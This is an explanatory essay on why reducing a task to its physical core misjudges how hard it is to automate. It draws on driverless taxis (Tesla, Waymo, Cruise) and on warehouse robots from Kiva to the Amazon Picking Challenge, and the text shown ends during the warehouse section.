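# Why reducing a task to its physical essence misjudges how hard it is to automate

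## What it means to reduce a task to its core

Forecasters of automation usually strip a task of its setting until only a physical or informational transformation remains, then ask whether a machine could perform it. This transformation is the task core, or the task's physical essence. Driving becomes turning camera images into steering commands, and radiology becomes turning medical scans into diagnoses. Some of these forecasts held up well, while others predicted automation years too early. One explanation for the early ones is that the core omits much of the difficulty, such as unwritten skills, dealings with other people, responsibility for accidents, and rare situations. Another is that the core itself was harder than it looked.

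### The eyes-and-brain argument

Tesla's case for self-driving cars is a modern example. On 22 April 2019 its chief executive, Elon Musk, and its head of AI, Andrej Karpathy, told investors why the cars would not need lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Most rival developers considered lidar essential. Miller's essay on the dispute, *Seeing Like a Sedan*, recounts Karpathy's argument that the people in the audience had driven there using their own eyes and neural networks: "You were not shooting lasers out of your eyes". He also argued that people had built the roads for human vision, so signs and traffic lights already present information in a form that cameras can pick up. Musk's shorter version, quoted in AI Magazine (2025), is that people drive with two eyes and a biological neural net, so eight cameras and a silicon neural net ought to do dramatically better.

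This is a good argument that driving without lasers is possible, since human drivers turn mostly visual input into steering. But it shows only that such a system is possible. Birds had shown for thousands of years that heavier-than-air flight was possible, yet nobody could have worked out from a bird that people would manage it in 1903, or what an aeroplane would cost. Musk put dates on his prediction anyway. He expected Tesla taxis with nobody in them in 2020. By September 2026, Tesla had more than 200 taxis running without a safety driver, according to *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service in bet riders lose 'no control' fears* (Condon, 2026).

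The Lifeboat Foundation's *Elon Musk reportedly demanded cameras over radar in self-driving cars* also quotes Musk calling cameras and neural nets the "only way" to a general solution. People's ability to drive without lidar doesn't support that conclusion, because it doesn't show that a machine would do worse with lidar.

Miller disputes the premise that people drive by sight alone. They also hear sirens, feel the tyres lose grip, and read the faces and gestures of other drivers. Most of this only adds to the list of inputs a car needs. Microphones and motion sensors are cheap, and New Atlas reported in 2019 that the computer Tesla presented that year already took in radar, GPS and ultrasonic data. Gestures are a more serious problem, because reading them requires knowing what people mean by them, which no sensor supplies.

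Waymo (2026), the driverless-taxi company that grew out of Google, disputes the conclusion itself, maintaining after more than 200 million driverless miles that cameras are not enough. Waymo has an interest in the answer. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt also favour its own head start. Waymo's claim is about safety over a very large number of trips, so a camera-only car that drives well for an afternoon neither confirms nor refutes it.

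### Where the habit comes from, and why engineers need it

Reducing work to elements is much older than computers. Frank and Lillian Gilbreth, American management consultants of the 1910s, called their version motion study. They divided a job into the smallest elements they could, studied and timed each one, and combined the best into a new standard method. To identify the elements, they filmed skilled workers against a ruled background with a special clock in the shot, and attached tiny electric bulbs to workers' fingers so that a photograph would trace the path of the hand. The 1918 London edition of *Applied Motion Study* lists sixteen elements that make up any piece of work, in varying order, including search, grasp, position, inspect and rest.

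*Applied Motion Study* (Gilbreth and Gilbreth, 1917) reports that one man's output at a braiding machine factory rose from 18 machines a day to 66 after a motion study, with no extra fatigue. These are a consultancy's figures for its own work. Much of the gain came from changing the man's surroundings. The Gilbreths supplied a special table that he could turn on its side halfway through the assembly, and they hung the parts on an upright rack in the order he needed them. Reducing the task worked well there partly because the Gilbreths also controlled the workbench. Nobody can rearrange a city's streets to suit a self-driving car nearly as freely.

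Economists who model automation make a similar reduction when they treat a job as a list of tasks, some of which a new technology can take over. In a 2025 comment reposted on Simon Willison's blog, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said he suspects most people would deny that their own job could be divided into well-defined tasks such that automating each one would automate the job. The same division seems plausible for other people's jobs, he argued, because outsiders don't know the nuances. Narayanan had no survey to support this, but the people who forecast the automation of a trade seldom practise it, and the core is the part of a trade that outsiders can see.

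Engineers need reduction because they cannot build a system without an input, an output and a test of success, and "images in, driving commands out" supplies all three. It also gave Tesla a routine for improvement, which Miller describes: find the situations where the system performs badly, search the recordings from customers' cars for similar ones, retrain the network on them, and send the new version to the fleet. Reduction can also expose costs that exist only by custom. In 2019 a Waymo car may have carried more than $100,000 worth of sensors and computers, by Miller's estimate, while Tesla's cameras and chips added perhaps $2,000 to the price of a car. If cameras suffice, that is an enormous saving, and only someone willing to ask what driving consists of would have looked for it. But forecasters go wrong when they treat the engineer's statement of the problem as a description of the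 whole job.

### What the core leaves out

**Tacit knowledge** is what skilled people know how to do but cannot fully put into words or rules. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* quotes his starting point, that "we can know more than we can tell". Riding a bicycle is the usual example. Frank Gilbreth encountered the same problem as an apprentice bricklayer. Two expert bricklayers, told to teach him the trade as fast as possible, taught him different methods, and neither taught the method he used himself. Gilbreth eventually worked out that each had three sets of motions, one for teaching, one for slow work and one for fast work.

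Polanyi and Gilbreth drew nearly opposite lessons from such cases. Polanyi accepted that motion study can identify the elementary acts in a skill and that this may help in training. But he held that performers lose their fluency when they attend to those acts, and could not perform at all if they attended to nothing else. Gilbreth concluded that workers were poor at describing their own skill and that a camera would record it better.

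Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, later distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge, which helps to settle how much each of them was right about. Some is unspoken only because nobody has bothered to explain it or because it is a trade secret. Some is bodily, like balancing on a bicycle. And some belongs to a community, like knowing how to ride that bicycle through traffic, which depends on what other road users expect, and those expectations vary from place to place and change over time. Programmers fail when they try to write rules for unspoken and bodily knowledge, but a system that learns from recordings needs no rules. Musk told the 2019 audience that Tesla's customers were all training the network whenever they drove, which resembles Gilbreth's filming on a much larger scale. Knowledge that belongs to a community is harder to capture, since a recording of how people behaved last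 year in Phoenix may be a poor guide to Boston this winter.

**Coordination** covers the signals, handovers and agreements with other people that get a task done. Drivers merging into heavy traffic, for example, negotiate with eye contact, body language and small courtesies. New Atlas observed that Tesla did not expect its cars to reproduce these. Musk's solution was an aggressive setting for Los Angeles traffic that owners could turn on if they accepted a slight chance of a minor collision.

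A collision also raises the question of **liability**, or who is legally and financially responsible when the task goes wrong. Lambert (2026) notes in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* that customers who use Tesla's driver-assistance software remain legally responsible for the car. Taking the customer out of the driving seat leaves the steering problem unchanged, but someone else, perhaps the manufacturer or the taxi operator, must then be willing to accept that responsibility.

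The **long tail** consists of the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together occur often, such as a fallen tree across the road or a lorry of an unfamiliar shape. Suppose there are 1,000 such kinds, and each turns up once in a million miles. A driver who covers 50,000 miles a year would meet about one odd situation a week, but would wait 20 years on average for any particular one. Testing finds the common situations quickly and the rest very slowly. Musk made this point in 2019, when he argued that simulators could never stand in for real roads because the real world has millions of corner cases.

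### Four meanings of "hard to automate"

Two people can disagree about whether a task is hard to automate while talking about different achievements.

The least demanding standard is to perform the core of a task once. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy recalled a faultless ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in about 2014, which made him think the technology was very close. Musk understood how little such a ride proves. "Demoware is easy; production software is hard," he told Fortune (2015), after a young hacker had built his own self-driving car, and he listed winter, rain and dust among the things that a demonstration leaves out.

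Performing the core reliably is a different achievement from performing it once. Reliability is how often a system succeeds across all the conditions it meets in use, not its best or average result in a test. Engineers often count it in nines, so 90 percent is one nine, 99 percent is two, and 99.99 percent is four. If a task comes up 1,000 times a day, a machine that is 99 percent reliable fails ten times a day, while one that is 99.99 percent reliable fails once in ten days. The two machines need quite different staffing despite their similar scores. Staffing also depends on whether the machine can recognise the instances it can't handle and pass them to a person as exceptions. If it can, one employee may be enough even at 99 percent, but otherwise somebody has to check all 1,000.

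Karpathy calls improving reliability the "march of nines", and his rule of thumb is that each additional nine takes the same amount of work. By that rule, a demonstration that succeeds 90 percent of the time has taken only a quarter of the work needed to reach four nines (99.99 percent), although it looks nine-tenths finished. The rule is a practitioner's impression, and Karpathy could not say whether Tesla had gained two nines or three during his five years there.

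How many nines of reliability a task needs depends on what counts as one instance of it. Patel put human drivers at about one mistake every 400,000 miles. That is a success rate of 99.99975 percent per mile, which is better than five nines, but 99.99875 percent per five-mile trip, which is four nines.

The next step is getting permission for unsupervised operation, meaning use in which no person watches each instance or stands ready to take over at once. Regulators must allow it and somebody must insure it. In 2019 Musk treated this as separate from the technical work. He said Tesla would finish the features that year, reach the point where the person in the car need not pay attention by about the second quarter of 2020, and convince regulators in at least some places by the end of 2020. Waymo now argues that unsupervised driving requires a system built for that purpose. It calls the gradual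 improvement of driver assistance a "false summit", arguing that no quantity of supervised miles can teach a system what it learns with no human backup. Waymo has an obvious interest in criticizing this approach, which is Tesla's, but in any supervised trial a person who steps in early prevents the developer from learning what the machine would have done next.

The last meaning is saving money, which can lag behind all the others. In the same 2025 interview, Karpathy said that Waymo's service was not yet economical and that remote staff were more involved with the cars than riders might suppose. "We've moved them to somewhere where you can't see them," he said of the people the cars were meant to replace. He admitted that he did not know the details of Waymo's operation, but any driverless taxi that needs one remote worker per car saves nothing on wages. A product can also earn money long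 before it is allowed to run alone, as driver assistance does while a human still supervises every mile.

### The rival explanation

The features that the core leaves out may not explain every late forecast. The people who made the forecasts say the core itself was harder than it looked. In July 2021, Musk wrote that he "didn't expect it to be so hard" and that general self-driving requires solving a large part of real-world AI. About two months earlier he had given the reason, which was that people designed the road system for "biological neural nets with optical imagers" (both quoted in Gizmodo, 2021). Karpathy had used the same fact in 2019 to show that cameras would suffice. Both uses are legitimate, because a camera can in principle cope with roads made for human vision, but those roads also demand something close to human vision, which roboticists have long known to be much harder for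 machines than it feels to people (Moravec's paradox).

Patel turned this into a forecast. He suggested to Karpathy that much of the time spent on self-driving went into basic perception and a little common sense, such as understanding what a person waving at the roadside wants, and that today's general AI models already have much of that ability. Adapting them to a new line of work would then be like bringing a finished driverless car to a new city, which is difficult but doesn't take a decade. Karpathy was skeptical about how much the models provide without further work, and thought they still had many gaps.

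Case histories can help to choose between the two explanations because each predicts different timing. If the core was the obstacle, most of the delay comes before a machine performs the core convincingly, and regular use in real work follows soon afterwards. Better AI should then shorten the wait for many tasks at once. If the omitted features were the obstacle, the delay comes after the core is working, and even a task with a very simple core could take decades to automate.

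The long tail makes the test harder to apply, because a picture of a rare situation is still a picture, and a defender of the reduction can say that "images in" always meant all images. It is more useful to count a failure against the core when it happens in ordinary conditions, and against the long tail when it takes an unusual combination of conditions. Some failures are still hard to classify. In May 2016 and again in March 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, struck the side of a white lorry crossing a Florida highway. In both cases federal investigators found that the vision system had failed to pick out the lorry against a bright sky, although white lorries and bright skies are both common.

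## Driverless taxis: from demonstrations to paid rides

Driving is a good place to start because forecasters have reduced it to its physical essence more openly than any other task, and there is a long, well-dated record of what happened next.

### From the autobahn to Phoenix

In 1994 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns fitted two Mercedes saloons with cameras and computers that could hold a lane at up to 130 kilometres per hour and overtake other cars. A year later his team's system did about 95 percent of the driving on a 1,600-kilometre trip on public roads. This was the first convincing demonstration of the core of the driving task, at least on motorways.

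The system still left about 80 kilometres for a human to drive, and it had trouble in ordinary conditions. Miller explains that its cameras saw only in black and white, so it could not distinguish white lines from the yellow ones painted over them at roadworks. Changes in the light also caused problems for the software. The system judged distance by comparing frames taken at different moments, so it needed several frames to locate a car that had just cut in, which happens on motorways every day. Under the rule that failures in ordinary conditions count against the core, Dickmanns had shown that the core could work but had not finished it.

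The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, made the next push because it wanted supply convoys with no soldiers in them. In 2004 it offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert. None finished, and the best travelled 7.4 miles before getting stuck on a rock. In 2005 five vehicles finished, and Stanford University's Stanley won, covering 132 miles in under seven hours. Miller credits the change to better software for combining laser, radar and camera readings into one model of the surroundings, since the best vehicle of 2004 had carried much the same sensors. DARPA moved the 2007 race to a mock city with junctions, traffic laws and other cars. The winner, Carnegie Mellon University's Boss, carried 11 lidars and more than $250,000 worth of sensors. These vehicles ran with nobody aboard, but on courses that the organisers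 controlled.

Google started its self-driving project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and made it a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use the cars within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals by 2021. In April 2019 Musk said that by the middle of 2020 Tesla would have over a million cars on the road with the hardware and features for full self-driving.

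Brin came closest. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. San Francisco followed in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024. Driverless rides for paying passengers began 25 years after Dickmanns's long drive and 13 years after Boss won in the mock city.

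### Who is running what in late 2026

Waymo is far ahead of other driverless taxi companies in the United States. It has 4,488 cars, judging by the number it recalled in November 2026, and gives more than half a million rides a week, or about 26 million a year. Americans take more than 3.6 billion ride-hailing trips a year, by Miller's figure. So six years after its service opened, Waymo has under one percent of the American ride-hailing market, which is itself a small part of driving.

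Tesla started its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a company employee in the front seat of each car. A month earlier, Musk had predicted about 1,000 cars within a few months. The first rides without a safety monitor came on 22 January 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reported, and used a single car. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Promised 1,000 Texas Robotaxis Last Year. It's Nowhere Near That* (2026) put the fleet at about 42 cars across three Texas cities by June. CarScoops had found only 20 in use during one week of May. The fleet has since passed 200.

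Tesla easily built a million cars with cameras. A federal investigation opened in October 2024 covers about 2.4 million Teslas, all of which need an attentive driver. It followed four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Sun glare is common, and trouble with it is some of the better evidence that the core task of driving with cameras as the only input was harder than Musk supposed in 2019.

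In China the largest operator is Apollo Go, which belongs to the search company Baidu and competes with smaller fleets such as Pony.ai and WeRide. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports that Apollo Go announced more than 118 million driverless miles in February 2026, when Waymo had about 170 million. In early April Apollo Go's cars suddenly stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, apparently causing several crashes. Outsiders cannot tell how safe these Chinese services are, because the government publishes no crash data and, according to Steven Shladover, who studies automated vehicles at Berkeley, censors remove the public's posts about such cars crashing or having problems.

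### How a Waymo drives

Waymo's cars carry three kinds of sensor. Lidar measures the shape of the surroundings to within millimetres, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. The car also carries a detailed map made in advance, which the software uses as one more input. This leaves more computing capacity for anything that has changed since the map was made, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. Musk called such maps a mistake in 2019, arguing that a car that depends on one will fail when the road changes.

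Software then turns all this into a planned path. Waymo at first used many small models, including one to spot pedestrians, one to track cars and one to notice a light turning green. It has since merged them into a few large ones. A separate vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes and passes hints to the driving software, but it is too slow to steer. An independent layer checks every proposed path and blocks any that would exceed physical limits, break traffic law or risk a collision.

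Waymo's checking layer is its largest departure from a pure "images in, steering out" design. Rivals including Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building single networks that turn sensor data directly into driving commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that Waymo had tried this and found that such networks alone could not meet its safety standard at its scale of operation. He did not dispute that a single network can drive, but said that even the best models sometimes make things up and that a moving car cannot start over when they do.

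The rest of the system runs only in the data centre. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, explains that engineers can't test a new version simply by replaying recorded drives, because the other cars in a replay do what they did on the day, whatever the new software does. If it brakes early, the car behind doesn't react. Waymo therefore simulates traffic in which the other road users respond, and drives tens of billions of miles in it. Another AI system, the critic, searches both simulated and real drives for bad behaviour, from broken traffic laws to uncomfortable braking. Engineers retrain the models on the bad cases, run the simulations again, and submit the new version to a safety review, which includes human judges, before release.

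Most of the ten lessons restate this design as advice. The lesson about replay is the most interesting for task cores because it has little to do with Waymo's commercial position. The recording contains every image and steering command, which is all the reduction requires. It doesn't show how other drivers would have responded if the car had driven differently, and dealing with such responses is a good part of driving in traffic.

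### The staff behind the empty seat

Waymo's reply to Senator Edward Markey (2026) describes what happens when the software can't interpret a scene with confidence. The software sends a request to a pool of remote staff, and someone with the right certification picks it up. That person may check whether the last passenger left a mess or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software compares the suggestion with its sensor data and can reject it. The worker then returns to the pool. The process takes seconds, and the software resolves most requests itself before anyone answers.

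Waymo says its remote staff advise its cars and do not drive them. The closest they come to driving is using a tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road at two miles per hour, which they had used only in training. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to ten miles per hour.

In February 2026, about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time for Waymo's fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026). About half of the remote workforce was in the Philippines. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, how often their cars request remote help, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

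Seventy people on duty around the clock in Waymo's four remote centres work 11,760 hours a week. Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week, so the average ride received less than two minutes of remote attention, even if the staff were never idle. This makes it hard to sustain Karpathy's worry in 2025 that the company had merely moved the driver out of sight. The calculation leaves out mechanics, cleaners and tow crews, so it doesn't show that the service makes money.

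Remote help can also go wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. The software could have rejected this information but acted on it.

Waymo sends its harder cases, such as those involving collisions, police or towing, to a senior team in the United States. Others fall to whichever public employee is nearest. After a fatal gas explosion, a deputy constable had to get into an empty Waymo and drive it out of the way of emergency crews (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*). Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has long written about automated driving, argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that first responders in San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the industry.

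### How many miles make a proof?

In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, start from the American death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet exactly that safe gets through any one mile without a death with probability R = 0.9999999891, and through n miles with probability Rⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that a fleet with no deaths is at least as safe as people, n has to be large enough that a human-level fleet would be that lucky only 5 percent of the time:

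Rⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to show that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers, even if no one died in that time. Google's cars had covered 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. To measure a death rate like the human one to within 20 percent, a fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths along the way. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test driving before it released them.

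Waymo released its cars first and counted the miles afterwards. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, just short of the RAND figure. But RAND's calculation requires that no one die over those miles, and people have died in crashes that involved a Waymo.

In January 2025 a car travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a man died, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents. Boing Boing (2025) reported that in September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo yielding to a pedestrian, and that another car then struck and killed the motorcyclist and drove off. A third death came after the June cut-off. According to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), a car in Dallas hit a man in August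 and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Reyes Law, a Texan law firm with no reason to favour Waymo, lists three fatal crashes through August 2026 and finds no evidence that a Waymo caused any of the deaths.

If only deaths caused by a Waymo count, the total is zero, and 271 million miles gives 94.8 percent confidence that Waymo's death rate is below the national rate for human drivers. That comparison favors Waymo, because the national rate includes everyone who dies on the road, even in crashes that one of the drivers could do nothing about. If every death counts, the same method needs about 578 million miles when there have been two deaths and 711 million when there have been three. This comparison is unfair to Waymo, because the national rate divides the deaths in a two-car crash by the miles of both cars, while this one divides them by Waymo's miles alone. Waymo makes no separate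 claim about deaths and says it hasn't driven enough miles to support one.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the evidence on them is much better. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with an injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or worse, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo chose the method, but it published the method in peer-reviewed journals and posts the data. The insurance institute's researchers counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, and found 68 percent fewer over about 50 million miles up to 2024. They found only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and slightly more crashes than human drivers would have had in Austin, where the sample was small.

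In an interview for *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cautioned that miles from earlier years may not reflect how Waymo's cars drive now, because the company keeps changing its software and vehicles. Waymo answers that safety researchers routinely pool data from different versions and that most of its miles are recent. I think Reimer's point applies more to new kinds of driving than to old ones. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways because it has driven too few miles on them, and the worst trouble of 2026 happened there.

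Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. The few plausible errors by Waymo nearly all involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. In October 2025, a routing mistake put a car on a freeway it was not equipped to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles steered around it. A fifth swerved into a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. When Understanding AI asked Smith how to judge responsibility for a stop in a forbidden place, he said one way to look at it is "would a taxi stop here?", a question that most taxi drivers could answer but that traffic law does not.

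### A blackout, closed lanes and a policeman's hand

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. Waymo's software correctly treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day. But the software sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm the choice first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* acknowledges that a spike in these requests created a backlog and that waiting cars added to the jams. The company suspended service and sent the cars to park.

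A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If each of 3,000 cars asks for remote help once an hour and each request takes a worker 30 seconds, the requests keep 25 people busy, and a staff of 70 is more than enough. If a blackout then turns off the traffic lights around 1,000 of the cars, and each of those cars sends a request every five minutes, they alone need 100 people. One worker can look after 43 cars only if the cars need help at different times, and a blackout makes many of them need it at once.

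Smith suspected this before Waymo confirmed it, and noted that some stuck Waymos were blocking others. Reducing driving to its physical essence mainly leaves out coordination here, specifically the handover between the car and Waymo's staff. A rare outage triggered the problem, although the cars had the right rule for it. Waymo responded by giving the software information about regional outages so that it hesitates less.

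Freeways were a more persistent problem. Waymo began carrying passengers on them in California in November 2025. In May 2026, after cars had driven into construction zones, it paused freeway rides everywhere, made corrections, and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On 5 November three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco and briefly drove onto the shoulder. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from running driverless cars on freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety".

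Waymo then recalled its whole fleet. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which led to a collision or an injury. For now, the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

I don't think the long tail explains these incidents. Road crews close freeway lanes all the time, and eleven incidents in six weeks, after a round of corrections, are too many to attribute to freak events. Cones and barriers are put there for drivers to see, and a driver that takes images in and gives steering out should be able to handle them, so the closed lanes count at least partly against the core. The patrol car failure was one of coordination, because the car missed an instruction. Officers slow a freeway by driving in a way that tells everyone behind to stay back, but a system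 that sees them only as slow vehicles would naturally overtake.

The same was true of the problem behind the other recall, which also covered all 4,488 cars. Waymos had failed to stay stopped for police officers who were directing them by hand. Three months earlier, Waymo had used this situation, an officer signalling at a crash, to show what its image-and-language model adds. The model may well help, but interpreting a gesture correctly in most cases doesn't ensure that the car will obey it every time. By 30 November, Waymo had a software fix for one of the two recalls and was still working on a fix for the other.

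None of these failures appears in the injury figures, because the cars hit nobody. Blocking a fire engine without touching it, for example, doesn't add to those figures.

### Tickets, crashes and the end of Cruise

Traffic law assumes that somebody is driving. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because the car had no driver. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers send a notice to the company instead. Texas had already addressed the problem in 2017 by treating the owner of the driving system as the operator under traffic law.

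Liability for a crash is simpler with a taxi fleet than with privately owned self-driving cars. Waymo owns the cars, wrote the software and runs the service, so an injured person has one obvious company to sue. If the car is privately owned, the owner, the carmaker and the software supplier could all blame one another. A human in the driver's seat can also be blamed. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in March 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver and not the company.

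A collision on 2 October 2023 did more than any other case to shape the industry. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was then Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car, which braked hard but ended up on top of her. The car then pulled over, as it was programmed to do after a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Pulling over is good advice after almost every collision. Any person would have known that this collision was an exception, or would at least have got out to look. That knowledge is tacit, since nobody would think to write it into a driving manual. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo's engineers may have made their own cars more cautious about moving afterwards, and describes a possible result. In November 2025 a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, stepped out of a moving Waymo, which braked, ran over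 his foot and stayed there for more than eight minutes. It should have moved, although staying still would have been right in the earlier collision.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and its regulators said the company had not been open with them about the dragging. Cruise's chief executive left within weeks, and the company later admitted that it had filed a false report with federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending about $10 billion on it. I suspect Cruise could have survived the collision if it had shown everyone the whole video right away. The loss of trust hurt the company far more than any damages a court would have awarded.

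### Did the law cause the delay?

Developers often blame regulation for the slow arrival of driverless taxis, and American states' laws differ enough to allow a rough test. Arizona's governor welcomed self-driving tests by executive order in 2015 and set terms for cars with nobody at the wheel in 2018. Texas passed a permissive statewide law in 2017 and barred its cities from adding rules. California allowed tests from 2012 but required a trained driver in the car until 2018, and has required a series of permits since. If regulation was the main obstacle, the taxis should have appeared promptly in Arizona and Texas and much later in California.

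Arizona did come first, in 2020, two years before San Francisco, but its dry weather and wide, straight streets may also have helped. Texas is better evidence of how much the law mattered. Waymo opened in Austin seven years after Texas passed its law and two years after it opened in San Francisco, where the rules were stricter and the streets harder to drive. For most of those seven years, anyone with a car that could drive itself reliably was free to run it in Texas, but hardly anyone had such a car.

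Law matters once the technology is ready. Tesla's driverless taxis started in Texas, and in May 2026 California's rules still did not allow it to run any there. That might explain a year or two of delay in one large state, but 25 years passed between Dickmanns's drive and the Phoenix service. Companies also limit their service where no regulator has asked them to. The November 2026 ban applied only to California, but Waymo also stopped its driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

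## Warehouse robots: moving shelves and handling goods

Robots have taken over one large part of warehouse work. At Amazon, they carry shelves to the workers, but people still do most of the stowing (putting single items onto the shelves) and picking (taking them off). If the law and the public caused most delays in automation, robots should have long ago taken over stowing and picking too, because a warehouse has no pedestrians, traffic police or public roads, and the company that owns the robots often owns the building.

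### Rebuilding the floor

In an ordinary warehouse, a worker with a list walks the aisles looking for goods. Kiva Systems, an American robotics company, moved the shelves instead. Its low, flat robots drive underneath a free-standing shelf unit, called a pod, lift it and carry it to a worker at a station on the edge of the storage area. By 2008, Kiva's founders had published an account of coordinating hundreds of these robots. Amazon bought the company in 2012.

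Here the task core, moving a load from one place to another, leaves out very little, because Kiva designed nearly everything the robot would meet. Every pod has the same gap underneath, and a grid of floor markers lets each robot locate itself. The same software directs all the robots, so none has to predict what another will do. A robot can move a pod without identifying whether it holds books or shampoo. Kiva arranged a whole building to suit its robots, as the Gilbreths rearranged a workbench to suit a worker.

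The robots spread fast. Amazon installed a later model, Hercules, at six European sites within three months in 2017, according to *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026) in the Chinese robotics newsletter 具身志. Amazon put its millionth robot to work in June 2025, according to Spider's Web's *W Amazonie pracuje już milion robotów i 1,6 mln ludzi. Na razie* (2026). By then it had robots at more than 300 sites, and most of the robots were shelf carriers. Koetsier's *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans* (2026) puts the fleet at well over a million and perhaps 1.5 million, roughly the number of people Amazon employs.

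People do the work that the carriers cannot. BTW Media points out that the worker at the station still has to identify, grasp and scan each item. Other staff repair the robots when they break down.

Ocado, a British online grocer, went further by eliminating the aisles. *The Box Does Half the Picking*, from the Substack newsletter atomsfrontier, describes how Ocado stacks its boxes 21 deep in a solid grid, while thousands of robots run across the top and dig out the box needed for an order. Ocado also builds such warehouses for other grocers. Kroger, one of the largest American supermarket chains, signed up in 2018, but in November 2025 it announced that it would close three of its automated centres and take a charge of about $2.6 billion. It would serve those areas from its existing shops and through delivery companies, and keep automated centres where orders were dense enough.

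Kroger's robots could do the work, but a centre full of robots costs nearly as much on a quiet day as on a busy one, while a shop can add or drop online orders at little cost. The Canadian grocer Sobeys has closed an Ocado warehouse too, and Warehouse Automation's *How Amazon robots continuously get smarter* links the closure to disappointing growth. Rebuilding a workplace for robots removes much of the technical difficulty, and Amazon had enough orders to justify the expense, but a company has to pay for the rebuilding before it knows how many orders will come.

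### A contest with 25 products

The obvious next step was to replace the worker at the station. Some roboticists thought grasping, the hard part of that job, was already a solved problem. Gill Pratt, who then ran robotics programmes at DARPA, said so in a 2012 keynote. Correll, Bekris and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge*, trace that belief partly to experiments with isolated objects on a table top.

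Amazon held its first Picking Challenge in Seattle in 2015. Each robot had 20 minutes to move twelve listed products from a Kiva pod into an open plastic tote without human control. The teams knew all 25 possible products in advance. A box of coffee stirrers was easy, but most sensors failed on a pencil cup made of black wire mesh. The organisers used only the twelve central bins of the pod because a typical robot arm could not reach the rest.

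A team from the Technical University of Berlin won using suction, with ten correct items and one wrong one in 20 minutes, a rate of 30 correct items an hour. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology came second with seven, and about half of the 26 teams scored nothing. Correll and colleagues give the winner's failure rate as 16 percent, probably because two of the twelve items never reached the tote. They estimate that a person doing a harder version of the task handles about 400 items an hour with hardly any errors.

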